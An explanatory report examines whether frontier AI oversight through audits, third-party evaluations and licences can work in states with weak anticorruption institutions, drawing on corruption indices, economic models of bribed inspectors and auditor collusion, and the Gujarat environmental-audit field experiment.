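# Does frontier AI oversight depend on a baseline of low state corruption?

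## What frontier AI oversight asks of a state, and how corruption is measured

Frontier AI oversight is the set of rules and checks that governments and outside experts apply to frontier developers, the companies that train frontier AI. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at the time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put the cut-off at a year behind the state of the art. They want oversight to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended model behaviour; theft of a model or of user data; and slower social harms, such as addiction to AI.

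Developers hold most of the information needed to judge whether they handle these risks well, and some of it should stay inside the company. Oversight therefore depends on officials who issue permits, auditors who read internal records and testers who probe the models. Any of them can take a bribe, give in to pressure or gradually adopt the company's point of view. A state guards against this with its anticorruption institutions, meaning the courts, prosecutors, audit offices, press and civil-service rules that expose and punish corruption. It is unclear whether AI oversight can work where those institutions are weak. There is little direct evidence, partly because the laws that give outside assessors a role in AI audits date only from 2026.

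### Audits, evaluations and licences

In an audit, someone outside a company checks its claims and practices against a standard in a structured way. Suppose a developer claims that only forty employees can copy the files containing its best model. An auditor would read the access logs, interview the security staff and might try to reach the files from an account that shouldn't have access. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as including deep access to non-public information, so an assessor who only reads the company's published safety report isn't conducting one.

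Third-party evaluation is narrower than an audit. A body that did not build the model tests its abilities or behaviour. For example, it might receive the model three weeks before release, have it attack a replica of a company network and count how often it breaks in. An auditor may use the result as evidence, but would need other evidence to establish who can steal the model or who in the company can overrule the safety team.

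Under licensing, an activity may not begin or continue without official permission. In aviation, for example, a new type of airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator certifies it as airworthy. An AI equivalent would forbid the release of a model above some level of capability until a regulator had issued a permit.

A state can base a licence on the work of private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. In aviation, public officials play a large part in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state assesses only the auditors. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government certifies or licenses to assess AI developers, so it would fit the radio pattern.

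Current practice in AI is looser than either. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that allow outside assessments usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust. The best current audits reach the lowest level. At the top level an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the two highest levels.

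### The links, and how each one breaks

Oversight is a chain of jobs that different people do. Someone writes the rule, grants the licence, chooses and pays the assessor, makes the assessment, reports it and punishes a failure. Several kinds of misconduct can break the chain, and the words for them overlap in ordinary speech:

- Bribery is a payment or favour to an official or auditor in return for a decision.
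- Collusion is a secret agreement between the overseer and the overseen to misreport.
- Regulatory capture is a regulator's or auditor's service to the regulated firm's interests, by lawful or unlawful means.
- State capture is control by private interests over the making of the rules themselves.

Political pressure can do the same damage without any private payment, as when a minister pushes for a national champion's model to be released on time. State capacity is the staff, skill, money and reach a state has to carry out its rules, regardless of how honest its officials are.

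| Link | Broken by dishonesty or pressure | Broken by lack of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Developers draft the threshold that exempts them (state capture) | Nobody in the ministry can specify a meaningful test |
| Granting the licence | An official sells the permit, or a minister orders it | Officials approve on the paperwork because they cannot check more |
| Choosing and paying the assessor | The company shops for a lenient auditor, or an official steers the work to a friend | No competent assessor will work for the fee on offer |
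| Making the assessment | Auditor and company agree to skip a test (collusion) | The assessor lacks computing power, expertise or access |
| Reporting it | The regulator buries the finding under pressure | The report arrives after the company has changed the model |
| Punishing a failure | A judge takes a bribe, or the government drops the case to keep an investment | The agency cannot afford the litigation |

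Choosing and paying the assessor is the step that deserves the most suspicion, because it can go wrong without anyone breaking a law. Under an auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract or a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues aim most of their safeguards at this step. They call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around, cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

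They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accounting firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards. This is sensible where the government is honest, but if private interests have captured the government, it would also give them a way to influence every auditor in the country through a single body.

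Dishonesty and incapacity are hard to tell apart from outside. A certificate stating that a model passed its security test looks the same whether the developer bought the certificate or the tester did not know where to look. Incapacity calls for salaries, training and computers, while dishonesty calls for having someone else pay the inspectors, rotating them, or using backchecks. Backchecks are unannounced repeat measurements that test whether an auditor or inspector reported truthfully. The pattern of errors helps a little with the diagnosis. Clumsy assessors should make mistakes in both directions and bribed ones should err in the client's favour, but lazy ones will also tend to pass everybody.

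Stein and colleagues treat an auditor's independence separately from its capacity, competence and access, and note that a body can build up the last three. They estimate that a public AI auditor in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees. They rank public bodies near the top for independence, alongside publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society, and recommend that the state take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests. But nearly all of their cases come from the United States, and they describe who audits in each industry without measuring how well the audits work. Their ranking also assumes that the state serves the public, and it could be reversed where the state does not.

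### Three versions of the claim

"Oversight depends on a baseline of low corruption" can mean several things, and evidence that supports one reading may count against another.

On the strong version, oversight fails above some level of corruption. Safe and unsafe developers can then get a certificate equally easily, so it carries no information about safety, and extra inspections only add more people worth bribing. Other countries would do best to ignore such a state's certificates. A single well-documented inspectorate that kept catching real violations in a very corrupt country would be evidence against this view.

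In the graded version, corruption steadily lowers the reliability of oversight, or raises the cost of keeping it reliable, with no threshold at which oversight suddenly fails. A more corrupt state needs more backchecks and better-paid inspectors to reach the same result. If all six links must hold, and each holds independently 95% of the time, the whole chain holds about 74% of the time. At 90% per link it holds 53% of the time, and at 80%, 26%. Real links are not independent, since the same minister may pressure three of them. They can also make up for one another's failures, as when a newspaper prints a finding that a regulator buried. Still, a gradual decline in honesty at each link can look like a sudden failure of the whole chain, which may be why the strong and graded versions are difficult to separate in practice.

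Under the design version, the answer depends on which links the local state controls. If a country hosts a data centre for a foreign developer, its officials decide who may enter the building, but the developer's home state or an international body might control the rule, the assessor's fee and the penalty. Local corruption would then matter mainly in decisions about access. Conversely, a state with honest courts that lets developers choose and pay their own assessors may get worse audits than a more corrupt state that assigns assessors at random. If the design version is right, two schemes in the same country, with officials drawn from the same pool, should differ in how honest their audits are when they differ in who appoints and pays the assessors.

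The graded and design versions can both be true if more corruption does more harm and the design of the oversight determines how much more. The strong version does not fit with them, because under it no design helps below the threshold. All of the versions apply to the United States and China as much as to any other state. Capture may be a bigger danger in the states that host the leading developers, where the firms are largest and governments most want them to succeed.

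### How the indices are built

Testing any version takes some measure of corruption, and people who take bribes do not file receipts. The best-known measures therefore collect perceptions.

The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) comes from Transparency International, an anticorruption organisation in Berlin. It scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). As the method note to Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* explains, the organisation collects no data of its own for the index. It takes 13 existing sources in which country experts or business people rate corruption in the public sector. The Economist Intelligence Unit's analysts, for example, consider whether officials misappropriate public funds, whether independent courts can try ministers, and whether there is a tradition of bribes to win contracts. Transparency International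 puts each source on a common scale by the formula

$$\text{score} = 45 + 20 \times \frac{x - m}{s}$$

where $x$ is the country's rating and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that source in the baseline year. A country needs at least three sources, and its CPI score is their simple average.

The World Bank's more elaborate Worldwide Governance Indicators cover over 200 economies on six dimensions, drawing on 35 sources that include surveys of households and firms. One dimension, Control of Corruption, measures perceptions of how far people use public power for private gain, including petty and grand corruption and capture of the state by elites and private interests. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes another, Regulatory Quality, as concerning a government's ability to design and implement rules "that promote private sector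 development". Regulatory Quality is therefore a poor measure of a safety inspectorate's skill. A country could score well on it with no AI inspectors, and strict licensing might even lower its score.

The World Bank treats every source as a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly. In its model

$$y = \alpha + \beta\,(g + \varepsilon)$$

Here $y$ is the rating a source gives a country, $g$ is the true quality of governance, $\varepsilon$ is the source's error, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ adjust for the source's own scale. A source with error variance $\sigma^2$ has precision $1/\sigma^2$. Its weight in the country's score is its precision divided by one plus the sum of all the sources' precisions. If one source has precision 4 and places a country at 1.0, and another has precision 1 and places it at 0.4, their weights are 4/6 and 1/6. The remaining sixth goes to the world average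 of zero, so the country scores about 0.73. The 90% margin of error is 1.64 divided by the square root of six, or about 0.67 either way. Most countries score between –2.5 and 2.5, and since 2025 the Bank has also published the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

### The scores, and how far to trust them

The table gives scores for seven states that host frontier developers or large AI data centres. The CPI figures and the spread of source scores come from Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*, and the margins are 1.64 times its standard errors. The last column gives World Bank figures second-hand, from the ranking *Control of Corruption* on the website HistorySaid, which labels them 2025 and omits the Bank's margins. That date is plausible because *Control of Corruption Indicator*, a page by the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, mentions a 2026 update of the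 Bank's data that largely describes 2025.

| State | CPI 2025 | 90% margin | Lowest and highest source | Control of Corruption (second-hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 70 | ±2.6 | 58–80 | 1.40 |
| United Arab Emirates | 69 | ±3.7 | 59–87 | 1.14 |
| France | 66 | ±3.0 | 55–78 | 1.22 |
| United States | 64 | ±4.3 | 37–85 | 1.07 |
| South Korea | 63 | ±2.5 | 49–76 | 0.93 |
| China | 43 | ±2.1 | 33–51 | 0.21 |
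| India | 39 | ±2.4 | 29–51 | –0.38 |

The two measures rank the states in nearly the same order, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share many sources. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests, as a rule of thumb for the Bank's own scores, treating a difference as not statistically significant if the two intervals overlap. Applied to the CPI, that rule does not separate the United States from any of the other four states in the upper group, or China from India. The gap between the groups is far too wide for the margins of error to explain.

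Even those margins are probably too narrow. The nine source scores for the United States run from 37 to 85, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 4.5. The published figure is 2.64, which is consistent with a correction that treats the 13 sources as the only ones that could exist. Without that correction, the American margin would be about ±7. The American score would also rise from 64 to 68 without the 37 from the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy. The World Bank dropped that source from its own indicators in 2025 because the consultancy's assessments were not designed for comparison between countries. The World Bank's model has a related weakness: it gives more weight to sources that agree with one another, so experts who share a mistaken impression would look precise.

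Perceptions of corruption also depend on who is asked. The CPI leaves out the general public's views. Vigers (2026), in *Record-High 89% in U.S. Say Government Corruption Widespread*, reported record public distrust in a country that experts score well above the world average of 42. The public may be reacting to scandal or to lobbying, which is often lawful, while experts may be slow to notice a decline. Some of the expert ratings are also old, and one of the sources for the American score covers January 2022 to January 2024. Both public and expert perceptions of the United States have worsened, however. Transparency International (2026) named the United States, the United Kingdom and France among the democracies with worsening scores, and counted five countries above 80, down from 12 a decade earlier.

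Among the factors behind Control of Corruption, MCC lists freedom from excessive regulations and registration requirements that create openings for bribes. A state that introduced AI licensing could therefore, in principle, score as slightly more corrupt for having done so. Cross-country studies that use the score to explain how well regulation works would then be slightly circular, because the score would partly reflect regulation itself.

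The biggest problem with using these indices for AI oversight is that they are national averages. One number covers customs officers, judges, tax inspectors and ministers, and the World Bank's *What are the WGI?* warns that WGI scores are often "too coarse to guide the design of specific governance reforms". The body that oversees frontier developers may be a new office of a few hundred people with its own pay scale and its own ties to industry. It could be much cleaner than the rest of the state, or much more captured, and neither index would change much. The CPI also excludes private auditors because it rates only the public sector.

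## What economic models predict when inspectors can be bribed

Since the 1970s, economists have modeled an inspector's choice to take or refuse a bribe as a comparison between an honest income and a dishonest one. A national corruption score cannot explain why inspectors in the same country choose differently. None of the economic models is about AI, and a model is not evidence that people behave this way. But the models are useful for working out whether honesty should fail gradually or all at once as corruption gets worse, and which parts of an oversight scheme determine that.

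### Paying inspectors to stay honest

The earliest of these models comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. An enforcer can take a bribe $b$, and the government catches a corrupt enforcer with probability $p$. Those it catches lose both the bribe and the job, and fall back on the wage $v$ they could earn elsewhere. In the last year before retirement, an enforcer stays honest only if the wage $w$ satisfies

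$$w - v \ge \frac{1-p}{p}\, b$$

If an enforcer in the last year of a career is offered a $100,000 bribe and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the job has to pay $400,000 more than the alternative that year to deter them from taking it. A year earlier, the premium can be about $19,000 at 5% interest, because a dismissed enforcer would also lose the final year's premium. Most of the reward can therefore come at the end of a career, like a pension, and new recruits could fund it themselves by posting a bond.

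This might work for a traffic officer, but an official who decides whether a frontier model may go on sale could be offered much larger bribes. By the same formula, deterring a $4 million bribe would require a final-year premium of $16 million, which no civil service would pay. Better detection would cost less, because the premium would fall to $1 million if the government caught four corrupt officials in five.

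Becker and Stigler also proposed giving enforcers a share of the compensation that offenders pay to victims. Rewards of this kind matter more when inspectors also decide how hard to look, as in Mookherjee and Png's *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995). In their model, a factory chooses how much to pollute and an inspector chooses how closely to monitor it. If the inspector finds a violation, the two can agree on a bribe. A higher penalty for corruption can then increase pollution, because the prospect of bribes gives inspectors a reason to look for violations. A moderate increase in the penalty makes bribes less lucrative without ending them, so inspectors look less.

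Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. That requires rewarding inspectors more for reporting a violation than the factory would pay to hide it. An AI auditor paid a flat fee gets no reward for reporting violations. But large rewards tempt inspectors to invent violations, or to threaten to. This danger seems serious in AI, where a test result can depend on how the tester prompts the model and an honest developer might struggle to refute a false finding.

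A state could instead tolerate bribery and raise its fines, but this may not be enough. Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* explains that bribes weaken deterrence because they are smaller than the fines they replace. If inspectors accept half of a $100 million fine as a bribe, the state could make up the difference by doubling the fine, but only if the company owns at least $200 million. Once the fine equals everything the company owns, spending money on catching bribery still strengthens deterrence even if bribery continues, because the violator has to pay the bribe and also risks being punished for it.

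### Collusion between the auditor and the developer

In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of a hierarchy, a principal relies on a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent is. The supervisor cannot forge this proof, but the agent may bribe the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to keep it hidden.

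*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A government backchecking AI audits could catch a false report by rereading the auditor's test logs. If the auditor took money to skip the one test the model would fail, the government would have to run that test to find out. The paper shows that the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Frontier AI testing is expensive and often inconclusive, so it probably does not meet that condition.

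A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows when collusion pays. Assume that auditor and developer are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gains and losses. A false pass is worth $G$ to the developer. A backcheck exposes it with probability $p$, in which case the auditor loses $L$ and the developer loses $D$. The auditor will not accept a bribe below $pL$, and the developer will not pay more than $G - pD$. There is room for a deal whenever

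$$G > p\,(L + D)$$

Suppose the false pass is worth $40 million to the developer, because it can release a model some months earlier, and $p$ is 0.2. The developer's and auditor's combined losses then have to reach $200 million to deter collusion. If the auditor would lose only $10 million and the developer $100 million, any bribe between $2 million and $20 million leaves both better off.

Now suppose that the developer can buy the checker too, with probability $c$. The chance of exposure falls from $p$ to $p(1-c)$, and the losses needed for deterrence rise:

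| Chance that the checker can be bought | Chance of exposure | Joint losses needed to deter collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $200 million |
| 0.5 | 10% | $400 million |
| 0.9 | 2% | $2 billion |

So far this fits the graded version of the claim about corruption. A more corrupt state needs heavier penalties, but the formula doesn't suddenly stop working at any level of corruption.

But penalties have limits. Under limited liability, a firm's owners can lose what they invested in it but not their other property. An auditing firm with $10 million in assets cannot pay a $100 million fine, so $L$ cannot exceed roughly $10 million plus the future fees the firm would lose. The developer is richer, but the law usually caps its fine as well. If the two maximum penalties add up to $500 million, they can deter collusion until $c$ reaches 0.6. Above that, no available penalty is large enough and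 the strong version becomes true. Doubling the backchecks, so that $p$ is 0.4, raises this threshold to 0.8. In practice, the threshold would also depend on the penalties AI audit laws allow and on what auditors earn.

Governments can also reduce $G$, which is the main lesson of Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a regulator knows more than Congress does about a firm and may hide information for the firm's benefit. The best response is to reduce what the firm gains from the regulator's silence, for example by letting it keep a smaller share of any costs it saves. This also gives the firm less reason to be efficient. For AI, the equivalent might be to release a model in stages, first to ten thousand users and then to a million, so that no single approval is worth $40 million.

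Laffont and Tirole also argue that an interest group's ability to capture the regulator depends on more than its willingness to pay. In their model, a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by how much more the industry knows than its political overseers. Frontier developers know far more about their AI systems than any legislature does. If Laffont and Tirole's model applies to AI, developers should have the most influence over rules that would preserve this gap in knowledge.

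### Officials who sell permits

An auditor can sell a false pass, and an official who issues licences can demand money from a developer who deserves one. Shleifer and Vishny's *Corruption* (1993) treats such an official as a seller who controls the supply of a government good and sets its price. The outcome depends on how many such officials there are.

Suppose a hundred companies each have a project, with values spread evenly from nothing to $1 million. If one office sells the only permit they need, it earns the most by charging $500,000, and half of the projects go ahead. If two offices each sell a permit that every company needs, and neither considers how its price affects the other's sales, each charges about $333,000. The total price rises to $667,000, and only a third of the projects go ahead. Together, the two offices' officials earn $22 million instead of $25 million. With six offices,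 about 14 projects go ahead. This is why Shleifer and Vishny expect very high corruption under weak governments that do not control their agencies.

Staged release therefore has a drawback in a corrupt state. When different officials must each give approval, a dishonest developer has to bribe more people, but more officials can also demand bribes from every developer, including honest ones.

If several offices compete to issue the same permit, applicants can go elsewhere and the bribe falls towards zero. That helps with a permit such as a passport, which nearly every applicant should get. With safety certificates, competition between corrupt certifiers could be disastrous, because it would also make false passes cheap. Assigning each developer to one certifier at random would prevent developers from shopping for the lowest bribe, but it would leave the certifier free to extort them.

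### When no regulation is better

In *The Choice Between Market Failures and Corruption*, Acemoglu and Verdier (2000) consider whether to have an inspectorate at all, while the models discussed so far deal with how to run one. Each company in their model chooses between a clean and a dirty technology. Both yield the same output, but the clean one costs more and benefits everybody else, so without government no company chooses it. The government can hire part of the population as inspectors, tax the companies they report as dirty and subsidise the ones they report as clean.

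Limited liability matters twice here. If the government could impose unlimited fines on companies, a handful of inspectors would be enough. If it could impose unlimited fines on inspectors, nobody would take a bribe. Since it can do neither, it has to pay inspectors a wage $w$ that makes honesty worthwhile:

$$w \ge \frac{1-q}{q}\,\sigma\,(\tau + s)$$

A corrupt inspector is caught with probability $q$ and can extract a share $\sigma$ of the tax $\tau$ plus the subsidy $s$ as a bribe. If wages are too low to deter bribery, every inspector is corrupt. All companies then earn the same income whichever technology they choose, and spending on inspectors is wasted. This is a simple case of the strong version of the claim, because a report of "clean" no longer carries information.

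The table applies Acemoglu and Verdier's formulas to one invented case, in which a company's output is worth six times the extra cost of the clean technology and inspectors can extract half of what is at stake.

| Chance of catching a corrupt inspector | Share of people working as inspectors | Benefit to others that justifies intervention (multiple of the clean technology's cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors are incorruptible | 29% | 3.4 |
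| 20% | 33% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 48% | 6.5 |
| Below 7.7% | – | No benefit is large enough |

The shares are unrealistically high because each inspector in the model can visit only one company, but the pattern is informative. As corrupt inspectors become harder to catch, a government that still wants to intervene needs more inspectors and has to pay them more. A large, well-paid inspectorate could therefore be a sensible response to the temptation of bribes or a sign that officials are enriching themselves. The case for intervention weakens gradually until it disappears below the last threshold, where the government cannot raise enough revenue to keep anyone honest, however much harm the dirty technology does. People who argue that AI risks are so large that even bad oversight must be worth having are assuming that their country is above this threshold.

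Acemoglu and Verdier then assume that some inspectors are harder to catch taking bribes than others. If only a few are hard to catch, paying every inspector enough to keep those few honest wastes money, and the best policy allows some bribery. They think this describes occasional corruption in rich countries better than the widespread corruption in many poorer ones. By their reasoning, a bribery scandal at an AI regulator would not in itself justify closing it.

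*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) compares regulation with lawsuits and with doing nothing. In its model, a company can subvert any kind of enforcement by bribery, intimidation, delay or political pressure, at a cost of $X$. It pays any fine below $X$ and subverts enforcement otherwise. The smallest fine that will make a company take a precaution is the precaution's cost divided by the chance that skipping it leads to a fine.

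Suppose that a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An inspector notices its absence half the time, so a fine of $20 million is enough. If courts penalise careless companies only after an accident, the fine has to be $200 million. If they penalise every company that has an accident, careful or not, it has to be $250 million, because the precaution saves the company only the four-point difference in risk. The best choice then depends on $X$:

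- If subversion costs the company less than $20 million, nothing works, and rules only add the expense of subverting them.
- Between $20 million and $200 million, regulation works and courts do not.
- Above $200 million courts can work too, and Glaeser and Shleifer prefer them because they do not force precautions on companies that don't need them.

Even in the middle range, if the precaution does nothing for half of the companies, accidents have to cause more than $500 million of damage to justify the cost of requiring it of all of them.

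If the company grows tenfold while the price of subverting an official stays the same, the precaution costs $100 million and the inspector's fine has to be $200 million. In a country where subversion costs $100 million, the inspectorate that could control the smaller company cannot control this one. Glaeser and Shleifer use this argument to explain why the United States turned from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917, when railroads and trusts had grown too large for judges to control. By the same argument, a country's corruption can be low enough for it to regulate most industries but too high for it to regulate the largest AI developers, which is a reason to worry about the states that host them.

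The argument also undermines part of the earlier collusion example, which held $c$ fixed while penalties rose. A developer facing a $2 billion loss will pay far more to bribe the checker than one facing a $200 million loss, so very large fines may partly offset their own deterrent effect.

Where $X$ is very low, Glaeser and Shleifer advise governments to leave even badly functioning markets alone. Their example is Russia's antimonopoly commission, which the government set up in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission could not stand up to large enterprises, so it drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might dominate a local market. The owners often had to pay bribes to get off the lists. An AI regulator too weak to confront a frontier developer might similarly target start-ups.

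The weakness of this advice is that it treats $X$ as fixed. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that laws can raise the cost of subversion, and they interpret American civil service reform as an example. A country that waited for strong institutions before regulating anything might never build those institutions.

Jean-Jacques Laffont spent much of his last decade studying what governments in this position could do. In *Regulation and Development*, he complained that the new economics of regulation, including his own work with Tirole, had ignored the specific characteristics of developing countries. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2009) survey the research that followed in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries*, and trace many disappointing reforms of water, power and other infrastructure to theory that did not suit local institutions. A regulator might lack skilled staff, answer to nobody,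 be unable to keep its promises, or work for a government that finds it costly to raise taxes. These weaknesses call for different remedies. More independence, for example, protects a regulator from ministers but makes matters worse if nobody else can hold it to account.

Independence is also hard to get. *What Anti‐Corruption Policy Can Learn* (2016) reviews the worldwide move to independent regulators, which began in the early 1990s after Britain led the way in the early 1980s. It concludes that the move had not dealt with corruption in developed or developing countries. A law declaring an AI regulator independent would not be enough to lower $c$.

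### Licences, audits, liability and fixed rules

Taken together, the models give a rough guide to how each instrument fails.

| Instrument | What a dishonest developer has to buy | Where it works best in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | An official's permission, before release | No single decision is worth much, and few officials can block it |
| Audit | The auditor's silence, and the checker's | Penalties are high and the developer cannot reach the checker |
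| Liability | A judge, a witness or years of delay, after the harm | Courts can make the largest companies pay |
| Fixed rule | Everyone who can see the violation | Enforcement is weak but not hopeless |

Liability looks least suited to frontier AI because rarer accidents require larger fines. If skipping a $10 million precaution creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, courts would have to impose a $10 billion penalty to deter this. The company would fight that penalty by every available means, and might already be bankrupt. Licences and audits apply before the harm occurs, so smaller penalties can be enough, but they depend on judgements by officials and auditors that outsiders cannot easily check.

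Fixed rules make oversight less dependent on low corruption. Glaeser and Shleifer's example is a ban on Sunday liquor sales, which may be easier to enforce than a tax on them because any passer-by can see that a shop is open. A similar rule for AI would bar developers from selling a model until 30 days after they publish its test results. Anyone could check the dates and report a violation. A rule that the model must be "adequately safe" would instead leave the judgment to an official, who could sell approval for a bribe.

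Fixed rules are crude. The 30-day rule would delay harmless models but would not stop a dangerous one whose developer had published a poor test on time. Some rules that look fixed also need a trusted observer. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training is precise, but outsiders cannot see the computation, so someone has to inspect the records. A fixed rule still depends on the people who write it, because it moves the opportunity for corruption from the inspector to the legislature. That change is an improvement in a country where inspectors can be bribed, but not worth making in one where developers draft the laws.

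Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, argues that regulation is common around the world because courts so often fail to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. A reply, *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, objects that regulators are also open to bias and subversion, and that neither courts nor regulators are better in general. The reply seems right about AI, because nobody knows yet whether judges or inspectors would be cheaper to subvert. A state can also combine lawsuits with regulation, which is one of the options in the published version of Glaeser and Shleifer's article (2003).

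### What the models leave out

These models assume that anyone will take a large enough bribe. Many real auditors would refuse a bribe that the models predict they would take, because of professional pride or fear of disgrace, so a model that leaves out such norms overestimates the cost of keeping people honest. Norms can also encourage bribe-taking in an office where most inspectors are corrupt. Field experiments, such as those with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, are a better guide to how much incentives matter.

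Most of the models also make collusion look easier than it is. The parties cannot enforce a corrupt contract in court, so either can cheat the other or demand more later. Faking a frontier AI audit might require a dozen engineers to stay silent, and any of them could talk to a journalist. Prison also matters to people who have no money left to lose, which makes the limited-liability ceiling less of a constraint. But these protections depend on working courts and a free press, and they are weakest where the formulas already predict trouble.

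Unlike a bribe, a threat costs the developer little and leaves no payment to trace. In the collusion example, an auditor who fears for a relative's job may sign a false pass without being paid. Glaeser and Shleifer come closest to covering threats, and they say their model describes intimidation and legal tactics better than bribes.

For frontier AI, the most serious omission from these models is a government that wants the audit to fail. Acemoglu and Verdier assume a government that maximises social welfare, and the principal in Tirole's hierarchy wants to know the truth. A government that sees a developer as a national champion may not want to know it. Such a government chooses how many backchecks to run, who runs them and whether anyone pays the fine, so it can bring the chance of exposure close to zero without anyone paying a bribe. Raising inspectors' wages would not help, because they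 would be doing what their employer wanted.

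## Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and licences

Field experiments can test some of the economic models' assumptions. Researchers decide by lottery which real firms or officials come under a new rule, so any later difference between the groups comes from the rule or from chance. None of these experiments involves AI; they concern factories, village roads, clinics and driving tests in India and Indonesia. They are the best available evidence on whether inspectors can become more honest while the rest of the country stays the same.

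### Changing who appoints and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Factories paid their own auditors, but the scheme had many safeguards on paper. Every audit team needed four members with technical degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

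Audit prices suggest that the safeguards did little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, considered the reports too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them.

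With the Board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants in two regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that needed an audit from a private firm. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
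- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

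Near the end, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect the visits. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit, and 73% as falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backcheck readings met the legal limit, and auditors falsely reported a further 29% as meeting it.

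The auditors also missed how clean some plants were. The backchecks found more very low particle readings than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a passing number was cheaper than taking a sample. Some of the false reporting was therefore corner-cutting. The plants had no reason to object because they still got the passing report they had paid for.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit for airborne particles, while backchecks put 14% there.

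Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, they found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The same firm, subject to the same courts and press, reported differently depending on who had appointed it, who paid it and who might check its work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

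The design version of the claim about corruption predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country's general level of corruption determines how honest its auditors are. The evidence was weaker when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings directly with the backchecks, which allows for real changes in pollution. The estimated improvement was about a quarter smaller than without the within-firm comparison, and a result that large had a 12% probability of arising by chance. But they had far fewer readings for that test.

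Nobody can say which part of the package mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of it. Two comparisons offer some evidence, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution at those plants jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately when the colleges had recently backchecked one of their clients.

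Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. An auditor whose work is not backchecked can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and a reputation for leniency still wins clients if auditors are not randomly assigned. A government that copied only the flat fee could not cite Gujarat as evidence that the fee would work on its own.

### What the regulator did with the truth

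About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the most polluted fifth of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average reduction, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

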